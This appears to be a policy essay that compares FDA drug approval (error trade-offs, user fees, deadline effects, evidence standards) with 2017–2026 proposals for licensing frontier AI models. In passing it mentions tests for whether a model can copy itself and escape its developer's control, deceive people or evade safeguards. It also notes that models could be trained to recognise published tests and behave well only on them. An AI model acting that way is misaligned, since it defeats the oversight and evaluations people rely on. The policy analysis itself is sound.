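A regulator can err by approving a drug that harms patients or does nothing for them, or by rejecting or delaying one that would have helped. Statisticians call approving an ineffective drug a Type I error and rejecting an effective one a Type II error. Requiring stronger evidence keeps out more ineffective drugs, but it also keeps out or delays more effective ones.

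The harm from a bad approval is much easier to see than the harm from a late one. After Elevidys went on sale, the FDA knew of two patients who had died of liver failure. When a useful drug arrives late, people die of a disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says companies rarely complain about delays because they don't want to antagonise the FDA or alarm investors. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to ask for one more study. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that fear of blame has made the FDA too cautious.

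Patients can draw attention to approval delays by organising, as AIDS activists did when they protested outside the FDA in 1988, but nobody campaigns for a drug that a company never developed because testing it would have cost too much.

### The 1962 law and the drug lag

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure these losses in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), a study of the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs worked. Companies introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the United States before the law, and an average of about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used data from before 1962 to predict the number of new drugs from the size of the market, and found no such fall in the predictions. He then compared what patients lost from the missing drugs with what they saved by not buying useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent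 to a tax of 5 to 10% on Americans' spending on prescription drugs.

His critics raised several objections:

- The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Regulation probably explains some of the difference, but much of the American decline would have happened anyway.
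- A simple count gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a major advance. If the law mostly discouraged minor variations, patients lost less than the count suggests.
- Peltzman found little sign that patients had wasted much money on ineffective drugs before 1962. But when the FDA reviewed the drugs it had cleared for safety alone, it judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

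William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, popularised the term "drug lag". He compared the drugs that reached the American and British markets between 1962 and 1971. Of the drugs that both countries eventually got, about twice as many had appeared first in Britain as in the United States. Later comparisons found that Britain kept its lead into the 1980s.

A lag harms patients only if the delayed drugs are good ones. Wardell estimated that practolol, a British heart drug, could save 10,000 American lives a year. In 1975 its maker withdrew it from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens. Other drugs of the same type, the beta blockers, prolong life after a heart attack, so Americans lost something by waiting, but they also avoided practolol's side effects.

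### What user fees paid for

In the 1950s the FDA approved most new medicines within a few months of an application, according to the Harvard Gazette. By 1991 the average review took 33 months. The two responses to this delay were accelerated approval, introduced the following year, and money for more reviewers.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that the FDA spends on reviewing applications. In return, the agency aims to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, which may improve on existing treatments. For standard drugs, it was 12 months at first and 10 after 1997. The FDA can meet the deadline by either approving or refusing a drug.

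KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell to 19 months by 2001. By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA was spending on new drug reviews.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster reviews gained patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by giving them earlier access to drugs. It put the loss from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years. The paper called that figure an extreme upper bound, since many of those harms would have occurred under slower reviews too. The researchers calculated the gain by estimating an economic benefit of $14 billion to $31 billion and converting it at $100,000 per year of life, rather than by counting lives saved. The result therefore depends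 on how much people paid for the drugs, which is a poor measure of health.

Critics of the 1992 law feared that the FDA would depend too heavily on the companies it regulates, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts. A company pays its application fee whatever the FDA decides, so it cannot buy an approval directly. But the agency negotiates its deadlines with the industry, and the fees pay many of its reviewers. The fee programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it, with the next renewal due in 2027, so the agency has a strong reason to keep companies satisfied with its speed. Funding reviews entirely from taxes would remove that pressure, but Congress would have to find the money every year, and patients waited much longer for new drugs before 1992.

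### Approvals just before the deadline

In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) tested whether deadlines lead to worse decisions. They expected reviewers to hurry as a deadline approached, so that approvals would bunch up just before it and those drugs would later have more safety problems. They therefore compared drugs approved shortly before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times.

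The FDA found mistakes in the data of a study linking approvals made soon before deadlines to safety problems, and the researchers published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both the original and corrected figures, which count a drug as having a severe safety problem if it received a boxed warning or left the market.

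| | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected figures, 1993–2005 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 at other times. If the near-deadline drugs had matched the others, only four or five of them would have had severe problems, so the excess is about nine drugs. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. But with numbers this small, a few disputed warnings can change the result noticeably, and Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five.

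Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first confirmed that approvals bunch up around the deadline. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Approvals from before the FDA had deadlines showed no such peak.

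The researchers then looked at 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that deadlines most harm the final stage of review, when the FDA settles the label and the plans for managing a drug's risks. They also pointed out that a missed deadline is visible immediately, while the results of a poor decision may take years to appear. Deadlines therefore push officials to decide quickly, even though fear of blame for a harmful drug gives them a reason to delay.

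The FDA disputed these conclusions. Janet Woodcock, then its drug chief, told CTV News that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, said the 2012 study contained clear errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. With corrected data and additional variables, they found no statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had an institutional interest in the answer, but the critique addressed the data directly.

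Drugs approved near a deadline may also be harder cases. Reviewers can approve a straightforward application early, while a drug with a worrying side effect may take all the time available. Such a drug would have more problems later even if nobody had hurried. But Downing and colleagues found the same pattern in a set of approvals that only partly overlaps with Carpenter's.

Vioxx was one of these near-deadline approvals. A few more weeks of review might have led the FDA to look harder at the heart attacks in Merck's early trial, but could not have replaced a long placebo-controlled trial. According to the 2012 study, deadlines may still help patients overall, even if hurried reviews cause some safety problems, because good drugs also arrive sooner.

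### How sure should a regulator be?

The harm approval can do depends on how strong the evidence must be, as well as on how quickly regulators decide. By convention, a trial must give a useless drug no more than a 2.5% chance of passing, whether the drug is meant for headaches or a fatal cancer.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, argued that this limit should depend on the disease. Their method, Bayesian decision analysis, adds up the harm from both kinds of mistake. In simplified form:

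expected harm = P(useless) × α × C₁ + P(useful) × β × C₂

Here α is the chance that a useless drug passes the trial, and β is the chance that a useful one fails. C₁ is the harm done by approving a useless drug, and C₂ is the harm done by rejecting a useful one. For a trial of a given size, lowering α raises β. The best α minimizes the total harm, so it rises as C₂ grows relative to C₁.

Isakov and colleagues used national data on the burden of disease to compare the harm of approving an ineffective drug with the harm of rejecting an effective one, for 25 of the deadliest illnesses. For pancreatic cancer, which had no good treatment, the best limit on the chance that an ineffective drug passes its trial was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the FDA's usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best limit was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the FDA's.

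Suppose companies test 100 useless drugs and 100 useful ones in trials large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a useful drug at the usual limit.

| Limit on false approvals | Useless drugs approved | Useful drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3%, as for prostate cancer | 1 | 28 |
| 2.5%, the usual limit | 2 or 3 | 20 |
| 25%, as for pancreatic cancer | 25 | 2 |

Raising the usual limit to 25% lets in about 22 more useless drugs and 18 more useful ones. This is worthwhile if missing a useful drug does at least a quarter more harm than approving a useless one. FEE, a free-market foundation, cites a five-year survival rate of 1% for patients with the most advanced pancreatic cancer. These patients have little to lose by trying a drug that may not work.

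But a useless drug can do harm beyond its side effects, because a patient may take it instead of a treatment that would have given them a few more months of life. It may also be hard to remove from the market, as Makena was. A contributor to the BMJ, the British medical journal, called the looser limit for pancreatic cancer a bad idea.

A looser limit might also change which drugs companies test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) modelled a company that knows more about its drug than the regulator does. Suppose the final trials cost $50 million, the low figure used in that model, and the company knows that the drug is useless. At a limit of 2.5%, the company can expect to profit from the trials only if approval would bring in more than $2 billion ($50 million/0.025). At 25%, that threshold falls to $200 million. Companies would then have a reason to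 test many more drugs they had little faith in. The paper acknowledged that lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' refusal to pay would discourage some of this testing, but the effect still weakens the case for very loose limits.

### One trial or two?

The FDA's traditional preference for two trials made its standard much stricter than 2.5%. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial by luck, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. Requiring a second trial also makes a useful drug more likely to be rejected. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 drugs if each trial had a 90% chance of detecting a useful one.

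| Drugs that really work | Trials required | Useful drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | One | 270 | About 18 |
| 300 | Two | 243 | Fewer than 1 |
| 50 | One | 45 | About 24 |
| 50 | Two | About 41 | Fewer than 1 |

When 300 of the drugs work, about 6% of those approved after a single trial are useless. When only 50 work, more than a third are. A single trial is therefore much more trustworthy when there was already good reason to expect the drug to work.

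Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad made essentially this argument in February 2026 when they announced the single-trial default. They accepted that two trials reduce false positives, but called the practice a "dogma" that made less sense now that researchers understand better how drugs work. BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026) reports that analysts at RBC Capital Markets expected lower development costs and "more evolution than revolution", since the FDA could still ask for further studies. In the same article, Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, asked what was wrong with the existing policy, which already allowed single trials. He had worked on drugs that did very well in a first study and worse in a second, as Makena did.

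The way the FDA made the change also caused trouble. Richard Pazdur, who had spent 26 years at the agency and had just become head of its drug centre, told The Wall Street Journal that he had to approve a press release containing a quotation written for him in support of the policy, before he had made up his mind about it. He retired in December 2025.

Makary and Prasad have since left too, and the FDA has not formally adopted their default. In June 2026 it published draft guidance that treats one trial plus confirmatory evidence as a routine way to prove effectiveness. The draft describes two versions of this:

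- One sound trial, together with strong evidence from outside it, such as results for a related disease or for similar drugs.
- One "highly persuasive" trial, with a clear effect on something like survival, together with evidence from earlier trials of the same drug.

Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. A commentary on Mondaq (2026) noted that the draft does not declare a single-trial default and may only describe what reviewers already did. It added that the acting commissioner had since sent a letter naming the FDA's guidance database as the place to find the agency's policies, which casts doubt on policies announced in journal articles. Another commentary on Mondaq (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, interpreted the draft as close to a new default, under which the FDA might have to justify any demand for a second trial.

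The draft also lets the FDA accept statistical results weaker than the 2.5% limit in some circumstances, and ask for stronger ones when a drug seemed unlikely to work. This flexibility is sensible, as the table shows, but someone has to judge how likely the drug was to work before the trial. Review teams may disagree, and companies will be optimistic about their own drugs.

Separate draft guidance from early 2026 covers Bayesian trials, which can combine new results with what researchers already knew. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), these trials may need fewer patients or finish sooner, but the FDA expects companies to test the design thoroughly in advance.

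### Rare diseases

Some diseases may have too few patients for even one ordinary trial. In February 2026 the FDA proposed a "plausible mechanism" approach for treatments that correct the underlying cause of such a disease. A company could show that its therapy reached its target and that patients did better than untreated patients usually do. The FDA said that evidence from several mutations in a gene might also support versions of a gene-editing therapy for mutations that no trial had covered.

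On 14 October 2026 the FDA announced a broader Rare Disease Framework Initiative. It wants review teams to consistently judge each disease by the evidence researchers can realistically collect. Only 5% of rare diseases have an approved treatment, according to BioSpace's *FDA's latest rare disease framework seeks to prioritize consistency in flexibility*. The initiative is still open for comment until 11 December, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Feedback On Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

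Companies have good reason to want consistency, because the evidence the FDA requires can change with its leadership. Makary and Prasad had insisted that uniQure, which makes a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, run a new trial in which some patients would have sham surgery. Karim Mikhail then succeeded Prasad as head of the biologics centre, and BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies* reports that under him the FDA decided the existing data were enough for a review.

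Patients and families also want more say. An anonymous commenter on the initiative, quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's new rare disease framework aims to leverage patient voices*, argued that people with a progressive disease are entitled to accept risks that a regulator might not choose for them. This argument is strong when the risks are known, but weaker when nobody knows whether the drug works, because patients then have little to weigh against the risk. That uncertainty can last for years, as with Exondys 51, which still has no confirmed benefit a decade after approval.

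If the FDA accepts less evidence before approval, studies afterwards become more important. But Eva Temkin, a lawyer quoted in BioSpace's *Busy FDA gives rare disease sector complementary pathways, unanswered questions*, says the draft guidance on plausible mechanisms leaves unclear what companies would have to do after approval. In late October the agency issued further draft guidance on individualised gene-editing treatments, which covers their management after approval. Legal 500's *FDA Signals A "Fit-for-Purpose" Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026) reports that company executives at a conference that week asked for proof that the promised changes would happen, and that several leaders wanted a system that would outlast the current administration.

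## What have people proposed as an approval system for frontier AI?

Lawyers, researchers and heads of AI companies have suggested that governments approve AI much as they approve drugs. They disagree about whether a regulator should approve a model's training, its release, or each of its uses.

### From algorithms to frontier models

Proposals to regulate algorithms the way the FDA regulates drugs are older than today's chatbots. Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" appeared in the *Administrative Law Review* in 2017. The AI Now Institute quotes Tutt's argument that complex drugs resemble "black-box" algorithms, whose workings are hard to follow. He expected dangerous algorithms to cause crises like those in the FDA's past, and hoped governments could learn from that history instead of repeating it. In 2019 Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell made a similar case in *Wired*. They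 wanted fixed points that would trigger a review, with some code examined more closely than the rest, just as the FDA examines drugs more closely than nutritional supplements.

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could also take licences away. Before release, a model would have to pass specific tests of, for example, whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts would check the results. The licence would cover a developer's work above that threshold, whereas the FDA approves one product at a time.

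In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls that he also testified to the Senate that year. When Senator Kennedy asked for his most urgent suggestion, Marcus named "preflight testing" of models that companies deploy on a large scale. He had in mind something like how the FDA weighs a drug's risks and benefits.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a law along these lines. *Certified Safe* says developers would need a licence, which they would get only if they managed risks, tested models before deployment, controlled their data and reported harmful incidents. A new oversight body could audit applicants and would keep a public database of incidents. But Marcus says the Senate's early interest came to nothing, and by July 2024 the AI Now Institute thought premarket rules of any kind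 were a distant prospect.

### A gate before general release

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) was the first of three detailed studies. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and reviewed how other industries check their products. The study's model was the FDA's regulation of Class III medical devices, the highest-risk category, rather than of drugs. It covers "foundation models", general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that other companies build on.

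A developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run but would not need permission for it. The developer would need approval just before making the model widely available. The study leaves regulators to decide which models need approval. They could consider how general a model is, how easily others can adapt it, and how many people and applications use it. Some of this becomes known only after release, so the regulator would need the power to move a model into a stricter tier later.

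The institute chose release as the main checkpoint because risks can begin in many places but start to spread when a model is released. For example, people had reportedly used GPT-4 to write code for stealing personal information. That ability might come from the model's training, from a release that allowed such requests, or from an application another company built. A regulator may not be able to tell which, but it can still act before thousands of businesses build on the model.

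The developer would have to submit several kinds of evidence:

- Records of the training data and of how the developer built the model.
- The developer's own tests, including "red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something harmful.
- Audits by independent organisations.
- Where useful, results from a "sandbox", a small trial in realistic conditions under the regulator's supervision.

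In 2023 there was no agreement on what a model should score to pass, so the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested starting with light requirements and extensive disclosure, then setting firm thresholds as tests improved. In the meantime developers could use staged release, giving a model first to a restricted group, such as vetted researchers, and widening access later. This approach is a sensible way for a new regulator to learn, but the first approvals would rest on weak evidence and be made when regulators had the least experience of judging models.

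The regulator would make the decision, with advice from independent experts and people the model might affect. Approval of the model would not cover every use. A power company that wanted to use an approved model to run part of the grid would still need the energy regulator's permission, although that second review should be easier.

All this would be expensive. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and the institute thought a European Union agency for AI should get far more. Developers above a certain size would pay part of the cost. The institute accepts that compliance costs could reduce the number of developers and help companies that are already large, so it suggests lighter rules and practical support for smaller companies with fewer users. That would protect competition, but the number of users is a poor guide to danger if one user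 could do enormous damage.

### Permission before training

The approval process in *Certified Safe* would start earlier. It is modeled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, though it also borrows from the FDA. Aviation is an attractive model because of its safety record. By the proposal's count, US commercial flights had caused two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year.

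Any developer planning to train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform, would have to go through the process. No existing model had used that much computing in 2024. The regulator could also call in a smaller model if its design was unusual. A hypothetical "Federal AI Administration" would then supervise the project from start to finish:

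1. The developer applies to train the model. It describes the design, data, timetable and safety measures, shows that its data centres are secure against theft, and predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training. A board of officials and independent experts decides whether training can begin.
2. During training, the regulator compares the model's test results with those predictions. If the model turns out much more capable than expected, the board can demand stronger safeguards or stop the run. A developer therefore has reason to predict accurately, because a high estimate means paying for unnecessary precautions and a low one risks a pause.
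3. While training continues, the regulator and the developer write a "certification basis", a list of everything the model must satisfy before release. They also plan experiments to test each item.
4. The developer runs the experiments. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of them, preferably without telling the developer which ones it will choose.
5. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a "model deployment card" stating how the developer may deploy it. Any other deployment is illegal.
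6. After release, the developer must follow safety instructions, and the regulator continues to test and inspect.

The third step depends on testable requirements. Aviation rules are precise. For instance, a two-engine aircraft that has reached 400 feet after take-off must still be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. Unusual designs must meet extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. For an AI model, the requirements might include a maximum rate of biased answers on a standard test. A model that could browse the internet unaided might also have to obey websites' instructions to automated visitors.

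When a model fails a requirement, the developer can change it and repeat many of the tests. The developer can also ask for approval of a narrower deployment that the requirement doesn't cover. The deployment card would then work rather like a drug's indication.

The proposal tries to avoid the slowness of drug trials. Training a frontier model took several months in 2024, so the two sides could agree on the tests during that time. The developer would submit results as they arrived, and the regulator would publish standard methods for common tests. *Certified Safe* nevertheless lists five difficulties that it considers serious enough to need much more work:

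- A developer could deploy a model without permission. It could submit one model for certification and release another, or use an uncertified model inside the company, where outsiders would not see it. The proposal recommends protecting whistleblowers, since it was an employee who told US regulators that Volkswagen had fitted its cars with devices to cheat emissions tests.
- The list of requirements could be incomplete. Regulators might leave out a danger that nobody had foreseen, or one that arises only when several smaller failures happen together.
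- The experiments could be unreliable, so a model might pass a test without having the property that the test was meant to measure.
- The computing threshold could go out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing.
- The process could slow American developers enough to cost the United States its lead in AI over rivals such as China.

The threshold could fail quickly as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth as many, and would never have to apply. The model size needed for a given level of ability has also fallen. Late in 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

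According to the proposal, small companies are less of a concern, although some may need subsidies. Few could afford to train such a model anyway, since the most capable ones cost more than $100 million each in 2024.

The second and third difficulties are the most damaging, because a certificate is of little use if the regulator cannot define what a safe model must do or test whether a model meets that standard. The proposal itself recommends improving testing methods and starting to define when a model is ready for release before any approval law takes effect. The FAA had decades of experience with aircraft, so its safety record cannot show how well the same procedure would work for a product that regulators understand much less.

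### Approving the use instead of the model

The third study, by the AI Now Institute, looks at drugs because the FDA has considerable influence over drug companies, according to its chapter *The Food and Drug Administration*. The institute took no position on whether the United States needs a new agency and called "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor, but it thought that particular FDA methods could work at particular stages of making and selling AI.

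On this view, premarket approval fits best when an AI product has a definite use. A regulator can ask, for example, whether hospital triage software finds urgent cases more reliably than nurses do, and whether it overlooks certain groups of patients. Nobody can list in advance all the possible harms of the general-purpose model underneath, so the institute suggested that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, might be a better guide for such models. At a minimum, developers should document their base models and training data so that regulators can properly examine the applications built on them.

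The AI Now study also gives more weight to benefits, which debates about AI have often taken for granted while concentrating on harm. The FDA weighs both. The buyer of an AI system may not be the person it affects. In our example, the hospital might save money while the patients bear the risk, so evidence of savings alone would not justify approval.

The Ada Lovelace Institute had already argued against leaving risks to the companies that build applications, because the risks may have spread by then. It has a good point about dangers that need no special application. If an ordinary chatbot can help someone attack a computer network, a health or energy regulator will never review that use. A check on the base model could test for specific dangers like this. It could not show that the model was safe for hospitals, which is why the British study proposed a second approval for high-risk uses.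 Two approvals would cover more risks but also cost more.

The studies agree that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale. American AI enforcement in 2024 mostly came after harm had occurred, and the AI Now Institute noted that rich technology companies can treat fines as an ordinary expense. Keeping a product off the market would cost them far more. Doctors and insurers also help drug regulators because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug, as Medicare largely did with Aduhelm, but AI has few equivalent groups.

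The institute acknowledged the FDA's faults, including rules that limit competition between drug companies and officials who move between the agency and the industry. It also asked whether the kind of licensing Microsoft had lobbied for would bring stricter scrutiny or merely protect established companies.

### The proposals of 2026

Debate over approval resumed in 2026, after a scare over the capabilities of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. President Trump issued an executive order on frontier AI in June. In July, Marcus wrote that the White House had introduced some testing before release since the scare, but without the independence, openness or legal force he wanted.

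Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the most detailed proposal that summer in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

A model would need review if it scored above certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks, regardless of its country of origin or whether it was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. This avoids one weakness of a computing threshold, because a model with dangerous abilities would still qualify even if it was trained with little computing power. But benchmarks can only be run on a model that already exists, so nobody would review the decision to train it.

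The body would test for skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design the tests at first, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that companies could not prepare their models for them. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with national security. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

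At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States. Until then, a company could release a model without submitting it, or after it had done badly on the tests.

SiliconANGLE reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published a similar plan about a month earlier. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants an "FAA for AI", a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. His version would give the government more power from the start and is closer to drug approval.

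Thirty days is also much shorter than the FDA's usual six or ten months. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) gives the period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to". An upper limit protects companies from delay but restricts testing time, and it could put the same pressure on reviewers that Carpenter and colleagues suspected in drug approvals just before a deadline.

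Marcus was delighted with the plan, especially its promise of independent experts on the board. A reader commented below his article that developers could train models to recognise published tests and behave well on them, but that companies might call the process unaccountable if the tests were kept secret. Hassabis wants secret tests, which would address the training problem but make complaints about accountability more likely, unless someone outside the body could check the tests.

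Industry funding is another weakness. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites research in which audits that depended less on industry money found more problems, and more serious ones. It still recommends compulsory fees, because an underfunded regulator would depend on companies for expertise instead. The FDA has made the same compromise by charging drug companies fees since 1992. A standards body would be safer if companies could not withhold their payments or bargain over its budget.

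The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Hassabis hoped the new body would be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

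In October Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called for a system much closer to the FDA's. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports that he wants companies to have to convince a federal regulator that a model is safe before they release it. Hinton said on a podcast that a drug company does "about $1 billion worth of work" to satisfy the FDA, and that a similar process "seems like the very least we should have for AI".

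That figure also shows why critics worry about cost. In 2024 *Certified Safe* projected that training a single frontier model would cost $1 billion by 2027. Tests on the scale of drug trials would therefore roughly double that cost. The largest companies could probably afford that, but a new competitor might not.

### Objections to any approval agency

Some critics reject the whole approach. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, argued that licensing would lead to "technological stagnation" and threaten American leadership in computing. A company earns nothing from its model while it waits for approval, and a foreign rival may not have to wait.

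Hassabis would apply his tests to every frontier model in the US market, so a Chinese company could not gain an advantage there by skipping them. It could still train and sell models elsewhere without a review. He hopes other countries will eventually adopt shared standards. Until they do, the objection about Chinese competition has some merit against a long approval process, but much less against a 30-day review.

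Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* raises a different problem, that nobody has explained what "proven safe" would mean. Drug law offers a partial answer by weighing benefits against risks, which Marcus wants for AI too. A regulator that considered only safety would struggle to approve any powerful model, since almost every useful ability could also do some harm. But weighing benefits against risks is much easier for a known use, as the AI Now study argued, than for a model that people can use for almost anything.

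The same article says that approval could violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech. AI models produce text and images, so forbidding their release without permission looks like "prior restraint", in which a government blocks speech before it is published. The AI Now Institute had noticed a narrower version of this problem, which is that the FDA's powers depend on how a company markets a drug, and marketing is a form of speech. A rule about selling AI might therefore be easier to defend in court than one about marketing it. A critic who considers the model itself a tool for speech would still object to a rule about selling it.

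*Out of Control* proposes instead that the government support voluntary testing, common standards and a quick response to specific threats. People who defend computer networks would get early access to powerful models. These measures would avoid most of the delay, but a company in a hurry could ignore the voluntary ones.

Governments could also rely on lawsuits and insurance. A developer could release a model without prior approval but would have to pay for any damage, and an insurer would charge more to cover a riskier model. Officials would not have to predict every harm in advance. Drug companies need approval and can still be sued, as Wyeth was after Diana Levine lost her forearm following an injection of its drug.

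Relying on liability works badly for very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $500 million (1% of $50 billion), so it would have an incentive to spend far too little on safety. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers could cover such a loss. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites nuclear waste and financial crises as cases where governments have had to take on the risk.

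Someone who suffers a smaller harm may have to prove whether the fault lay with the base model, the company that adapted it or the business that used it. The institute wants the law to settle how these companies share liability, as well as requiring approval.

### How much evidence would follow release?

The proposals differ most in what they would require once a model is in use.

| Proposal | Evidence after release | Possible action |
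|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Reports of incidents and near misses, complaints from users, audits when concerns arise, extra checks after major changes | Inspect the developer, demand new evidence, make it restrict, suspend or retire the model |
| *Certified Safe* | Repeated tests of capability, an incident database, inspections, a sample of tests after changes to the model | Fine the developer, suspend or revoke certification |
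| Hassabis | Cooperation on critical vulnerabilities | Not specified |

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes gathering reports from the widest range of sources. Both a model's original developer and the companies that build on the model would report problems, and an ombudsman would collect complaints from the public. Websites that host models for download would remove dangerous ones or alert the regulator. The institute expects reports to miss many problems, so it also wants the regulator to investigate on its own initiative, as the FDA does with Sentinel.

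*Certified Safe* is more specific about testing. The developer and the regulator would regularly repeat their tests using the latest methods for bringing out a model's abilities. They would need to do this even if the developer had not changed the model, because new software can make an existing model more capable. Unlike a European conditional marketing authorisation, the certificate would not need regular renewal, so the regulator would have to act to end it.

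The AI Now study offers lessons rather than a complete design. It recommends learning from the FDA's database of adverse events, but warns that tracing a problem to the right component of an AI system may be difficult. Hinton's remarks, as Entrepreneur reports them, concern the evidence before release.

Hassabis gives the subject one sentence, proposing that developers work with the standards body to fix critical weaknesses that emerge after release. That is very little for a plan whose 30 days of testing would leave many questions for later. The British study has a related gap. Its first approvals would rest on exploratory evidence, much as accelerated approval rests on a surrogate endpoint, but none of its 16 recommendations sets a deadline for developers to supply the remaining evidence.

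## Which parts of the drug model do AI rules already contain?

For this comparison, the drug model has five parts: approval before release, a required standard of evidence, an independent reviewer, duties after release, and power to remove the product. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to get approval before it releases a frontier model, but both have adopted other parts of the drug model. The EU has put at least a weak form of the other four into law. The US government has relied mainly on voluntary agreements, although in June 2026 it used export controls to force two models out of use.

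### How 90 days of early access became "up to" 30

In early May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the administration's plans for frontier models to the FDA. Officials had drawn up the plans after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a leaked draft of the executive order, which offered the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch.

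The draft order was much weaker than Hassett's comparison suggested. Companies did not have to take part, so a developer could have released a model without showing it to any official. A clause also ruled out using the order as authority for mandatory licensing. The one mandatory provision directed the Attorney General to enforce the law against people who used AI to break into computers.

President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony at short notice and told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker". Görgen cites a Washington Post report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had each spoken to the president since the previous evening. Sacks worried that voluntary reviews might become mandatory.

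Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The main change, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, was that the government would get access for "up to" 30 days. Sacks called this "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a week and still comply. Testers with so little time have even more reason to hurry than the drug reviewers Carpenter and colleagues studied.

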